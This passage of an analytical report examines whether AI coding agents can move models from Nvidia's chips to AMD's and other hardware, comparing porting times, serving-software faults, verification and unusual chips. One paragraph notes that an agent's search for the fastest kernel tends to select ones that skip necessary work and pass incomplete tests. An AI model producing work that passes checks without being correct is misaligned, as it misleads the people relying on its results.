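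A month of tuning doesn't always close the gap with Nvidia either. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports that the MI355X's throughput on Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, rose 7.7-fold in 25 days. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs in one rack, still had 4.7 to 5.3 times the throughput. Faster kernels alone would not have closed the gap, because most of the AMD setups used only four or eight GPUs and some of the difference came from the hardware and from how the software spread the model across the GPUs.

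### Anthropic's head start

When Claude began the port, Anthropic already trained and ran its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Its engineers had therefore adapted the models to three very different chips, and an agent could test a fourth version against the correct outputs they already had. A company whose software assumes Nvidia's hardware throughout would start with less of this work done.

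The MI355X was also a fairly easy chip to port to. It had been on sale for about a year, and Shan and colleagues point out that AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source. An agent that needed a fast attention kernel could read AMD's and adapt it.

Well-organized software can shorten a port even without a strong agent. Modular (2025), which sells software for running AI models on different makes of chip, got its system running on the MI355 in 14 days. It says 99.9% of its code is independent of the chip. Its kernels take details such as tile sizes as adjustable parameters, so its engineers only had to revise the kernels that the new hardware affected. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the reasoning is sound. The example also suggests that ports usually take 6 to 12 months partly because of how companies have written their software.

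Claude alone probably doesn't explain Anthropic's result. An agent, three earlier ports and a well-documented chip all helped, and no public evidence shows how much each contributed.

### The purchase that followed

On July 22, 2026, the day before Brown spoke, AMD announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of its MI450-series GPUs, with the first gigawatt starting in the first half of 2027. AMD will deliver the GPUs, which are MI455Xs, in 72-GPU racks called Helios. One published design allows 246 kilowatts per rack. At that rate, 2 gigawatts would power about 585,000 GPUs, or fewer if the total also covers cooling and other equipment.

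AMD also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. In November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026) reported that AMD was due to buy about half that amount in shares alongside Anthropic's stock market listing. Engineers at both companies will use Claude to improve ROCm and speed up workloads on AMD's GPUs, and AMD will adopt Claude widely in its engineering.

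Each company therefore gains if investors and customers believe that Claude makes AMD's chips easy to use, so independent measurements would be useful. Still, an order of this size is some evidence that Anthropic was satisfied with what it saw.

The weekend test's influence on the order is harder to judge. Fierce Network presents the test as part of how Anthropic evaluated AMD before committing. But Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, and Brown called access to compute central to meeting customer demand. AMD also says, based on its own tests, that Helios delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's competing Rubin rack.

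Other large customers had reasons unrelated to agents for choosing AMD. OpenAI and Meta have each agreed to take 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs. OpenAI's agreement lets it acquire up to 10% of AMD's stock. Shan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Meta could get back as much as 105% of what they pay if they buy enough GPUs and AMD's share price reaches $600. Few engineering costs would outweigh such a discount. AMD's investment in Anthropic is less generous, because AMD receives Anthropic shares in return.

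Engineers' pay was probably never the main obstacle for a buyer of this size. If a conventional port takes 30 engineers nine months and each engineer costs $500,000 a year, the total is about $11 million, or 0.2% of the $5 billion that AMD has pledged to invest.

The time saved may also have mattered less than it seems. If Anthropic had started a conventional port in July 2026, it would have finished between January and July 2027, roughly when the first gigawatt is due. The agent probably helped more by letting one engineer find out within days whether the chip was worth buying. Before agents, a company might have had to commit dozens of people for months to learn this, and many companies would not have tried.

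Anthropic also has to redo part of the work because it tested the MI355X but ordered the MI455X, which has a different instruction set. In July, the public software for the new chip was far from ready. Shan and colleagues found that PyTorch had only just gained basic support for it, with no automated tests on the chip and some of the most important kernels missing.

The second port may be easier in one respect, because designs that work well on Nvidia's GPUs should suit the MI455X better than they suited the MI355X. Besides its groups of 32 threads, the MI455X has a simpler arrangement of caches than its predecessor and a unit for fetching data in the background that is almost identical to Nvidia's. An agent with access to Anthropic's Nvidia kernels could draw on their designs.

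### Ports in minutes and hours

In January 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had moved a program's entire CUDA backend, the part that does its calculations on the GPU, to AMD's ROCm in about 30 minutes without a translator such as HIPIFY. The main difficulty was that the two versions laid out data in memory differently. The report spread quickly, and people took it as a sign that Nvidia's advantage was disappearing.

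It is weak evidence for that, since HIPIFY can already convert most of the code in many CUDA programs. The agent also solved a problem that renaming could not fix, but half an hour is too short to tune a program for large-scale use.

Infinity's work for D-Matrix is more ambitious. Infinity's founder says agents rebuilt CUDA-like software for D-Matrix's accelerators in about 10 hours. These chips do much of their arithmetic inside the memory, so a GPU kernel's design may not suit them. A software layer that resembles CUDA could also help with many later ports, because each customer would have less to rewrite. However, the founder has a product to sell, and there is no public measurement of how fast customers' models run on the result. CUDA also contains many libraries and tools that Nvidia has developed over almost two decades. Ten hours of work may reproduce the parts that one chip needs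 first, but it can't have reproduced and tested everything.

### Meta's mixed fleet

Meta offers better evidence about software in daily use. According to Zhang and colleagues, it runs Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's GPUs and its own accelerators, called MTIA, to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier. Its recommendation models use many unusual operations, and each operation may need a separate kernel for every make and generation of chip. With 200 operations and five types of chip, Meta would have to write and maintain 1,000 kernels.

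Meta built an agent system called KernelEvolve for this problem and described it in a December 2025 paper. Like other kernel agents, it tests many versions of a kernel and builds on the better ones. It also adds information about the target chip to the language model's prompt. This information matters most for Meta's private MTIA hardware.

KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on each of three hardware platforms. Meta reports that the system cut development time from weeks to hours and that its kernels run in production models. This is stronger evidence than the 30-minute port that agents can do useful work across several makes of chip. But KernelEvolve writes kernels one at a time and doesn't move a complete model unaided.

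Meta's engineers moved complete models to AMD's MI350X, but they had to change much more than kernels. The two efforts suggest dividing the work so that agents write the many kernels and engineers handle problems that span several layers of software. Anthropic's weekend of work suggests that agents are beginning to handle those broader problems too.

### Chinese developers and Huawei's chips

Chinese companies have a stronger reason to switch because US export controls restrict their access to Nvidia's best chips. Their experience also shows how different training is from inference.

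The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips after encouragement from the Chinese authorities. DeepSeek could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers working at its offices. It returned to Nvidia's chips for training and kept trying to use Ascend for inference.

Training is harder to move than inference. It involves constant traffic between chips and needs additional kernels to calculate how to adjust each weight. Small numerical errors can also build up over many steps. An operator can restart a failed inference server and lose a few answers, but a fault in training may spoil days of work before anyone notices.

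In January 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image-generating model, entirely on Ascend chips. That model is much smaller than the largest language models, so DeepSeek's problem may remain for those. Neither company credited coding agents with the move. These cases mainly show how hard the work was for people, including the chipmaker's own specialists.

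### The cases side by side

The table includes ports by engineers as well as agents, because the agents' times mean little without a comparison.

| Case | What moved | Starting point | Time | Speed reached | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to AMD's MI355X | Prompt processing for one model | Models already running on three other makes of chip | About 3 days | "Usable", no figure | Test before a large order; production use unclear |
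| Reddit developer, to ROCm | One program's GPU code | Working CUDA code | About 30 minutes | No reliable comparison | Demonstration |
| Infinity, for D-Matrix | CUDA-like software layer | Not public | About 10 hours | No public figure | Demonstration |
| Meta's KernelEvolve | Single kernels for Nvidia, AMD and MTIA | Specification of each operation | Hours per kernel | Often faster than PyTorch | Production |
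| Meta's engineers, to AMD's MI350X | Ten recommendation models | Models tuned for Nvidia | Not public | 101% of the B200's throughput on average | Production |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AMD's MI355X | Inference for one open model | Public model and serving software | 1 day to run, 26 days to tune | From 20 to 2,256 tokens per second per GPU | Public benchmark |
| DeepSeek, to Huawei's Ascend | Training of a new model | Software for Nvidia's chips | Abandoned after failed attempts | None | Returned to Nvidia for training |

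The shortest porting times come from the cases with the least information about how fast the ported model runs. Where developers published a measured speed for a whole model, they had either spent weeks tuning it or had not disclosed how long the work took. This may partly reflect secrecy, since Anthropic has little reason to tell competitors how efficiently it serves Claude. But it also reflects different ideas of when a port is finished. An agent can show within hours or days that a model runs, while an operator about to buy half a million GPUs also needs to know the throughput of each one. On a 2-gigawatt order, software that runs 10% slower than it could wastes the equivalent of 200 megawatts of hardware.

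A strong agent can probably get one model's inference working on a documented GPU in days, if the developer has a correct version to test against. Making it competitively fast probably takes a few more weeks, or less if the agent can work on many kernels at once and has enough chips for testing. No public case yet shows an agent moving large language model training to another make of chip.

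## What keeps buyers on one platform once kernels are cheap?

By July 2026, AMD's software for a single eight-GPU server had improved so much that Shan and colleagues no longer saw it as the company's main weakness. They thought Nvidia's lead now lay in running one model across many servers. Agents that write excellent kernels don't close that gap by themselves, because many faults arise where kernels, networks and memory must work together. Buyers also need to know that the new system's answers are right, and checking them takes chips, which AMD's developers are short of.

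### One model, many servers

When the same chips process prompts and write answers, a burst of new prompts stalls the answers already in progress, as *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) explains. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so a 100,000-token prompt needs almost 10,000 trillion operations, not counting attention. Eight MI355Xs running at half their peak 16-bit speed would take about a second to do this. If they processed the whole prompt in one go, everyone else's answers would freeze for that second. Serving software can split a long prompt into pieces and write a few tokens of other answers in between, but the two jobs still compete for the same chips.

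Disaggregation gives each stage its own chips. This avoids this competition and lets the operator choose how many chips each stage gets, but the KV cache then has to move between them. Coding agents make this harder because they resend the whole conversation at every step. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) recorded such traffic and found a median input of 142,000 tokens and a median output of 444. On DeepSeek-R1, an input of that length would produce a cache of about 5 gigabytes. Moving all of it at the speed measured between two AMD servers would take about 0.12 seconds. Most of the input repeats the previous request, so good software keeps the old cache and sends each new request to the machines that hold it.

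Many of the largest open models also need to be spread across servers because they are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts per layer and uses 8 per token. Each GPU holds 32 experts from every layer when the model runs on 8 GPUs, but only 4 when it runs on 64, which leaves more memory for users' caches.

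Spreading the experts out also lets a GPU do more work with each read from memory. Suppose each GPU serves 64 users, each contributing one token per step. On average, an expert receives 8/256, or 1/32, of all tokens. With 8 GPUs, each step has 512 tokens, so each expert gets 16. With 64 GPUs, each step has 4,096 tokens, so each expert gets 128. In both cases the GPU reads the expert's weights once, but with 64 GPUs it does eight times as much work with them. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia reports up to 2.28 times the output per GPU from spreading experts over 16 or 32 GPUs instead of 4 or 8.

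This technique, wide expert parallelism, depends heavily on the network. In nearly every layer, each token's data must travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and back. Good software hides the delay by computing on one batch of tokens while another is in transit. This kind of overlap was on the roadmap for early 2025 of SGLang, an open-source serving program. AMD's version was added in February 2026, and within days a maintainer asked for its removal because it had broken the automated tests.

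### Features that work alone and fail together

In April 2025, SemiAnalysis listed good support for disaggregation among the features AMD lacked. AMD then added many of these features, but combining them often broke the system. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) called this AMD's "composability" problem.

The main reason is that each feature changes how the software divides data among the chips, and other features may rely on the old division. vLLM's developers had to fix one such fault for the language model MiniMax M3. The model's attention cache has four parts, called heads, that GPUs can share out. In one setup, four GPUs processed prompts and eight wrote answers. vLLM checked that each of the eight held half as much as each of the four. But a head can't be split, so each of the eight held a whole one, and every head was stored twice. The check failed, so vLLM didn't transfer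 the cache, and the model scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

Disaggregation and an eight-GPU group each worked on their own, so testing them separately would have missed the fault. Six optional features make 64 possible combinations, which need testing again for each new model or chip.

AMD had a similar failure with DeepSeek-R1. GSM8K scores were above 95% with disaggregation alone, but fell to nearly zero when operators also let each GPU handle attention for its own share of users. AMD has fixed that problem. By July 2026, several of its features worked together on DeepSeek V4, but one setup for the language model Kimi still caused a memory fault, and another ran only with a common speed-up turned off.

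By Shan and colleagues' timeline, open software for Nvidia's chips has combined disaggregation with wide expert parallelism since early 2024, while AMD's first public instructions for doing so date from January 2026. AMD now disputes that its results lag Nvidia's. Its *Win on TCO* (2026) reports costs for disaggregated DeepSeek-R1 that are competitive with those of Nvidia's B200, and lower at some settings. Schilling's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports that AMD ran part of the MLPerf benchmark on 512 MI355Xs in September. But DeepSeek-R1 was more than a year old by May 2026, and a run on 512 chips may consist of many separate copies of a model, which is much easier than spreading one copy across many chips.

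AgentX is a harder test because it replays long sessions with coding agents. The table shows how AMD's MI355X compared with Nvidia's chips in August 2026. ATOM is AMD's serving program, and the GB300 NVL72 is a 72-GPU Nvidia rack.

| Model | MI355X with open-source software | MI355X with ATOM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Matched the B200 per dollar until August 21, then fell behind | Faster from start to finish than the B200 on vLLM, but not on SGLang |
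| Kimi K3 | Unusable for long sessions in the first week | Better value than the GB300 NVL72 on vLLM at some speeds |
| MiniMax M3 | Nvidia far ahead | No separate figure |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Nvidia more than 20 times better at one speed | No separate figure |
| GLM 5.3 | Nvidia up to 5 times as cost-efficient at one speed | Better value than the GB300 NVL72 at some speeds |

The results with ATOM suggest that much of the gap comes from software. But most AI laboratories don't want to use ATOM in production because it lacks many features, so the open-source column is more relevant to them. The gap also depends heavily on the workload. In July, Shan and colleagues reported that AMD had caught up with the B200 on MiniMax M3. A month later, AMD was far behind on long sessions with the same model, and Quilici and colleagues blame AMD's managers for rewarding engineers only for tuning short, single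 requests.

Some of the causes lie outside the kernels. Until version 7.14, ROCm had no function for copying many blocks of memory in one batch, so software that moved old caches to the CPU's larger memory had to copy the blocks one at a time. In August, none of vLLM's AMD backends supported splitting a single long conversation across several GPUs.

Nvidia's software also has features that fail when combined, so its advantage, though large, is a matter of degree. Operators split Kimi K3's layers across several B200 servers because the model is too large for one. vLLM could not use speculative decoding with the layers split this way, so for a while the MI355X did much better than the B200.

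Software support for wide expert parallelism matters more for AMD's next rack, Helios, because it is AMD's first to link 72 GPUs through switches, a design that should suit the technique. In July, Shan and colleagues found no working wide expert parallelism for Helios at any level of the software. AMD's communication library, MoRI, had gained some support for the new chip, but in a part that SGLang did not yet use. Five or six engineers were responsible for nearly all the work planned on MoRI for the rest of the year.

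Agents can help with this work. Shan and colleagues' small team used them on several faults, including the one that blocked MiniMax M3. Its engineers still had to guide the agents, and testing each attempted fix took several servers.

Disaggregation can also weaken lock-in. Only the cache passes between the two stages, so each can run on a different company's chips. AMD and Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a silicon wafer, plan to divide inference this way. eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips* warns buyers not to rely on the companies' projection of a fivefold efficiency gain, partly because moving the cache takes time. The transfer software is becoming less tied to one vendor. In June 2026, Nvidia accepted AMD's code into NIXL, its open-source library for moving caches, although a year earlier it had refused to help AMD adapt to changes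 in another communication library.

### Wrong answers at one batch size

The most worrying fault in AMD's software reduced accuracy. Shan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on AMD's chips with SGLang, MoRI and expert parallelism, varying the number of simultaneous requests. The model scored about 80% on GSM8K with 64 simultaneous requests and about 94% at every other load they tested.

That drop more than triples the wrong answers, from 6 in 100 to 20. It is also much too large to be due to chance. If the test used all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, random variation would typically move the score by about one percentage point.

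An earlier version of the fault was worse. One kernel added up the experts' results in memory it hadn't cleared, so leftover numbers could get into the sum. The model wrote fluent text but scored zero. AMD fixed that kernel in June. It attributed the remaining drop to rare numerical cases in the kernels that convert numbers to smaller formats, which occur only with a batch of 64. As of July, AMD had declined to prioritize a fix.

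A kernel with such a fault can pass its tests because software often uses different code for different batch sizes. An engineer who tests batches of 32 and 128 may never run the code for 64. In service, the batch size changes as users come and go, so the errors appear and disappear. Someone who investigates a bad answer by resending the question on its own will probably get a good one.

Smaller losses of accuracy are even harder to find. Telling a score of 93% from one of 94% takes several thousand questions at each batch size. The number format, prompt length and features in use can also affect accuracy, so few operators will test every combination.

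Quilici and colleagues describe several other faults that ordinary kernel tests would miss:

- **Data in the wrong place:** SGLang's developers hid facts in a 127,500-token text and asked the model to find them. When the two stages divided the cache differently, it got 2 of 128 right. After a repair it got all 128. A speed test would have rated the broken version highly.
- **The wrong number format:** AMD's MI300X uses a different 8-bit encoding from Nvidia's chips, so the same bits represent a different number. vLLM read MiniMax M3's cache in the wrong encoding, which altered the values before the kernel used them.
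- **Numbers that are too small:** A 32-bit position can distinguish about 4.3 billion places. Beyond that it starts again from zero, and the kernel reads the wrong data without an error message. Tests with a small cache never reach the limit.
- **A fast but faulty kernel:** Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM times several versions of a kernel and uses the fastest. One corrupt version crashed five of seven test runs. After the developers removed it from the list, seven matching runs finished without a crash.

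The last case is especially relevant to coding agents, which also search for the fastest version. A kernel that skips necessary work often runs faster, so a search over thousands of kernels will tend to select ones with errors its tests don't catch. Whole-model tests help, and AMD's GEAK includes them, but they need to cover customers' actual loads and prompt lengths.

### Xu and Lattner on verification

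Bing Xu, who left Nvidia in April 2026 to found the software startup INT21, calls verification the main bottleneck. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), he therefore expects CUDA's tools for checking and improving code to become Nvidia's next moat as more developers use agents. He thinks CUDA has the richest set of these tools and that they will make agents more productive on Nvidia's chips.

The best reply is that agents can build tests too. *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) describes how one engineer directed agents to replace CUDA on an Nvidia DGX Spark. Nvidia doesn't document the chip's machine code, so the agents worked it out from small test programs, an open-source compiler and the chip's own behavior. Their first kernel ran on September 26. By October 21, a 35-billion-parameter language model ran without any CUDA libraries, and its output was identical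 to an exact reference calculation.

The tests were unusually thorough, covering every possible 32-bit input to nine mathematical functions, about 4.3 billion per function. Checking every input is only practical for very simple functions. A function with two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion possible combinations, which would take seven months to check at a trillion per second, and a matrix multiplication has thousands of inputs or more.

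Stapleton's case is only a partial answer to Xu. The agents used Nvidia's compiler to help learn the machine code, and the system still needs Nvidia's open-source driver module and its firmware. The project also covers a single machine, so faults between servers cannot occur. Still, the project shows that a small team can create a serious set of tests within weeks, without the vendor's help.

A buyer leaving Nvidia has another advantage that Xu overlooks. The model already works on Nvidia's chips, so the buyer can send the same requests to both systems and compare the results. Small rounding differences complicate this, because they can change one word and, with it, the rest of the answer. Still, comparing the probabilities that the two systems assign to each next word would reveal many faults. Verification is probably the main bottleneck, but that doesn't give Nvidia a lasting advantage.

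Chris Lattner, who runs the software company Modular, told Business Insider that the excitement over agents is "very overblown", The Next Web reported. According to 凤凰网's longer account, he accepts that agents make chip software easier to build but considers the improvement gradual. He argues that writing code is a small part of the job, and that tuning it for production matters more because it determines what the AI costs to run. He also says top engineers write most chip software, so agents have few public examples to learn from. Lattner has a commercial interest in this view, since Modular sells software for moving models between chips and agents could become a cheaper alternative.

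For single kernels, recent results are strong evidence against Lattner's argument. Agents now both write and tune kernels, even for an unfamiliar chip such as FuriosaAI's, and documentation can make up for much of the missing public code. Improvement hasn't been very gradual either, with large gains between successive Claude models.

Lattner's view holds up better for whole systems. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* includes an August 2026 report on TileRT, which compiles the entire answer-writing stage of a model into a single kernel. SemiAnalysis found that agents speed up tuning within known designs, but new kinds of redesign still need experts. A single huge kernel also makes an agent's job harder, because a profiler can't show how long each step takes. More capable agents may overcome this, but such work will probably remain difficult for longer than writing ordinary kernels.

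### Agents need chips to test on

An engineer working on disaggregation used to need a couple of servers. Now one engineer may run dozens of agents, each of which can start more agents, and all of them need GPUs to test their code. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD has enough GPUs for work on single servers but far too few for work across several.

AMD expected 2,000 more MI355Xs for its developers in July 2026 and another 6,000 GPUs later in the year. A test on four eight-GPU servers takes 32 GPUs, so these 8,000 GPUs could run 250 such tests at once. Twenty-five engineers with ten agents each would use all of the GPUs if each agent ran one test at a time. Even with these additions, AMD would have less than a tenth of Nvidia's long-term development capacity.

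AMD's developers also lose time because many of their GPUs are in temporary clusters, so they sometimes have to move their work from one cloud provider to another. In July, managers took machines away from the team that works on vLLM, and it missed its deadline for reaching 90% of Nvidia's coverage in the tests that can block a faulty change. Software for running models on Kubernetes, which most large inference services use, had no nightly tests with AMD's own network card. Shan and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of test machines, since AMD's engineers were willing to do the work.

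The shortage also limits how quickly developers find wrong answers. SemiAnalysis found the fault at 64 requests because it tested accuracy at many loads. Testing every model, chip and combination of features this way takes far more GPU time than testing each kernel once. AMD's change of instruction set adds to the testing, because developers must keep testing the MI355X while they prepare software for the MI455X.

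Simulators could reduce the need for hardware. vLLM's developers used one to start work on the MI455X before they had many chips, and Shan and colleagues suggest simulating whole groups of servers. Developers can use a simulator to rule out designs that are clearly too slow. It is less reliable at finding faults that depend on exact timing or undocumented behavior, so the final tests still require real chips.

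The largest buyers can partly get around the shortage by testing on their own chips. One percent of the AMD GPUs that Anthropic plans to install could be almost 6,000, close to the number AMD planned to add for its own developers late in the year. Smaller companies have to rely on what AMD and the open-source projects have tested. Agents may therefore free the biggest laboratories from Nvidia sooner than they free everyone else.

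### Whom do agents favor?

Because coding agents help every chipmaker, including Nvidia, they can make it much cheaper to leave Nvidia without closing the performance gap between platforms. A buyer who can port a model for almost nothing will still stay with Nvidia if each token costs twice as much on a rival chip.

Agents probably narrow the gap between Nvidia's kernels and its rivals'. Suppose Nvidia's software reaches 60% of its chip's peak speed and a rival's reaches 40%, an advantage of 1.5 times. If agents remove half of the shortfall on each chip, Nvidia reaches 80% and the rival 70%, and the advantage falls to 1.14 times. The rival gains more because it starts further from its chip's peak.

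New features don't have that ceiling. If Nvidia's chips get a technique that doubles throughput a year before AMD's do, perfect kernels on AMD's chips won't make up for it during that year. Agents help AMD only if they shorten the wait by more than they speed up Nvidia's next feature. Xu similarly says the outcome depends on whether rivals catch up faster than Nvidia advances.

One of AMD's two advantages is that its compiler and most of its kernels are open source. When a model fails, a customer's agent can trace the fault from the serving program down through the kernel and compiler, then propose a fix. CUDA's compiler and mathematical libraries are closed, so an outside agent has to work without seeing their source code or reverse-engineer the machine code. Shan and colleagues think this openness leaves AMD better placed as agents do more of the programming, if it can solve its shortage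 of test GPUs.

AMD also has more to gain than Nvidia from extra labor. Nvidia has long had far more software engineers, and agents reduce the value of that lead. A team of five or six people, like MoRI's, could use agents to take on work that once needed a department. Agents should help startups even more than AMD, though startups have fewer chips for testing.

Models have been trained on much more public CUDA code than code for rival platforms, which still gives Nvidia an advantage where a rival's documentation is poor. Nvidia also uses agents to work on CUDA. Ankit Patel, its vice president for the developer ecosystem, says they speed up the work and let Nvidia test CUDA on a larger scale. These agents can presumably read Nvidia's closed source code, which customers' agents can't, and they have more GPUs to test on.

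New techniques also tend to reach Nvidia's chips first, because outside developers write for the hardware that most people use. TileRT, a recent example, runs on Nvidia's GPUs and supports only a few models. With one user at a time, it reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s. The fastest earlier result was 181, on a GB300 rack.

Few inference customers write CUDA code themselves, but the open-source serving programs they use often run much better on Nvidia's chips, as the AgentX results show. Marshall Choy of the Korean chip startup Rebellions claims that CUDA "is no longer a factor" in inference because customers use these programs. The results better fit Patel's answer that inference and agents increase the need to optimize hardware and software together.

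Evidence from the autumn is mixed. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) report in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that Google's Ironwood chip (TPUv7) delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5 397B, in a test that used single requests rather than long sessions. Google has worked with the developers of PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang to support its chips, and its customers now include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A rival can therefore beat Nvidia on cost for some work, though Google also had years of experience running TPUs for its own services.

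Nvidia has meanwhile moved on to Rubin. In Nvidia's measurements on recorded coding-agent sessions, a Rubin rack processed up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). The largest ratio probably comes from a setting where the older rack does badly. In November, NVIDIA (2026) claimed the lead in a new MLPerf test of inference for agents. Nvidia published both results itself, but they suggest that AMD's new racks will face a much stronger competitor than the MI355X did.

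Wheatley (2026) reports in *With $23M in funding, Luminal is the latest startup* that most AI work still runs on Nvidia's chips. Buyers also lack some of the information they would need to switch from Nvidia. In *AMD targets cloud training and inference*, Peddie (2026) considers the throughput of AMD's new chips competitive but says customers still need prices, energy figures and tests on real applications.

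AMD is getting new models running sooner. AMD took many months to catch up with Nvidia on disaggregated DeepSeek-R1, but its disaggregated, low-precision version of MiniMax M3 was ready on the day the model was released. That version still ran long sessions poorly two months later, so the delay in getting a model to run has shrunk faster than the delay in making it fast.

Even if the gap persists, buyers may move some of their work off Nvidia. In August, AMD's chips were better value than Nvidia's racks for Kimi K3 at some speeds, but far worse for Qwen3.5. When each port took a year, a company had little reason to maintain both platforms for a few models. If a port takes days, the company can run each model on whichever chip is cheapest that month, and Nvidia has to compete for each model.

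## Could agents also make radically different hardware usable?

When a company moves a model from Nvidia's chips to AMD's, the model's arithmetic stays the same and only the code that performs it changes. Changing the code isn't enough for chips that calculate with electrical currents or light. These chips could in principle use much less energy, but the usual models run badly on them, so their users need different models and perhaps different ways of training. Agents can probably do much of this work when researchers have already published a suitable method, but there is much less evidence that agents can invent one.

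### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is deep learning. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, passes the network's error backwards through its layers to work out how to adjust each weight. Researchers had invented it by the 1960s and applied it to image-recognition networks in 1989, but deep networks took decades more to gain wide acceptance. The processors of the time were bad at matrix multiplication because all the data had to pass through one narrow channel to memory.

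Progress came when researchers started using GPUs, which companies had developed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, researchers solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Chip design also follows the methods that succeed. Once neural networks were profitable, chipmakers built accelerators around matrix multiplication, which made other approaches more expensive to try. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Chipmakers have little reason to fix this. A new chip pays off only if people use it for more than three years, so chipmakers design for models that already have customers.

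Lock-in therefore lies in algorithms as well as code. An agent that writes perfect kernels can't help much if the model depends on operations that the new chip does badly. The argument's weak point, as Hooker acknowledges, is that it's hard to check whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Capsule networks, for example, may have lost because they weren't good enough.

### Three degrees of change

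| Degree of change | Example | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| New kernels for the same arithmetic | Moving a model from Nvidia's B200 to AMD's MI350X | Fast, correct code |
| A new number format or tighter memory limit | 4-bit numbers on the B200 | Code, and a changed model that stays accurate |
| A new kind of device | Analogue, optical or neuromorphic (brain-like) chips | Code, a suitable type of model and perhaps a new training method |

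Agents' record is strongest on new kernels, but they can also help with some unusual digital hardware. Hooker called even simple programs for FPGAs, chips with rewirable circuits, "very painful and time consuming" to write. In *Agent Factories for High Level Synthesis*, Bhandwaldar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) used general coding agents with no special training in hardware on a related task, optimizing programs that software then turns into circuits. With ten agents, the designs ran 7.07 times as fast as the baseline on average.

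A new number format is harder because it can make the model less accurate. The B200 calculates fastest with 4-bit numbers, which can have only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. In Nvidia's version of the format, each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 12, the factor is 2, and the available sizes become 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. A value of 0.4 in the same block rounds to zero.

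This is a particular problem in training, where the model's weights are adjusted using many small values. One remedy is to round at random, so that 0.2 becomes 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, which keeps the average right. Another is to mix the numbers before rounding, which spreads out a single large value. Nvidia's researchers combined these techniques and kept a few layers in a more precise format. They reported in 2025 that a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way was almost as accurate as an 8-bit version.

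Agents are well suited to this kind of work because they can try different formats for different layers and compare each result with the original model. Chipmakers also have good reason to help, since the models that need the new format already have customers.

### A language model for an analogue chip

An analogue in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. The inputs arrive as voltages, and the currents through the cells add up to the result of a matrix multiplication. This saves energy because the weights never have to move to a separate arithmetic unit, but every stored weight is slightly inaccurate.

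Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, measured how this affects language models on a cluster of 16 such chips. They describe the error with a simple formula:

stored weight = intended weight × (1 + *σZ*)

Here *Z* is a random number from a standard normal distribution and *σ* is the noise level. Their tests on the chips used an effective noise level of 0.15, at which a weight of 0.40 typically ends up between 0.34 and 0.46. The errors stay the same from one calculation to the next because they come mainly from how each cell was made and programmed.

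Most language models write one token at a time and can't go back, so if they get one number in a calculation wrong, everything after it builds on the mistake. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over many rounds, beginning with the tokens it is most confident about and leaving uncertain ones until more of the surrounding text is in place. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) named text diffusion as a method that researchers might be neglecting because it lacks efficient hardware.

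Feng and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model of similar size. The table shows their scores on the GSM8K maths problems.

| Model | Rounds | Digital chips | Analogue chips | Time per answer on the analogue system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | One token at a time | 74.8% | 51.2% | Not given |
| LLaDA-8B | 128 | 64.2% | 50.3% | 1.42 seconds |
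| LLaDA-8B | 256 | 70.2% | 62.8% | 2.81 seconds |
| LLaDA-8B | 512 | 74.1% | 71.2% | 5.58 seconds |

Llama is the better model on digital chips, but LLaDA is clearly better on analogue ones if it gets enough rounds. With 512 rounds, switching from Llama to LLaDA recovers about 85% of the accuracy that Llama loses on analogue chips. The comparison isn't perfect because the two models got slightly different prompts, but a pair of 125-million-parameter models with matched training showed the same pattern. The noise raised the ordinary model's prediction error by 0.75% and the diffusion model's by only 0.19%.

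The delay in choosing tokens seems to be part of the reason. When Feng and colleagues forced a small diffusion model to commit to tokens at the start instead of eight rounds later, subsequent mismatches rose from 26.5% to 83.5%. To test whether the model was averaging out random errors, they also drew new errors for every round, but this gave no consistent advantage.

The chips also need software that cuts each weight matrix into tiles, moves weights away from defective columns and sends data to the right chip. Digital hardware handled everything except the large matrix multiplications. A coding agent could plausibly write all of this software, but Llama would still score 51.2%. The larger gain came from choosing a different kind of model, and a developer without one must pay for a new training run. Feng and colleagues give no matching energy figures for a GPU, so it is unclear whether the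 switch would be worthwhile.

### An optical computer
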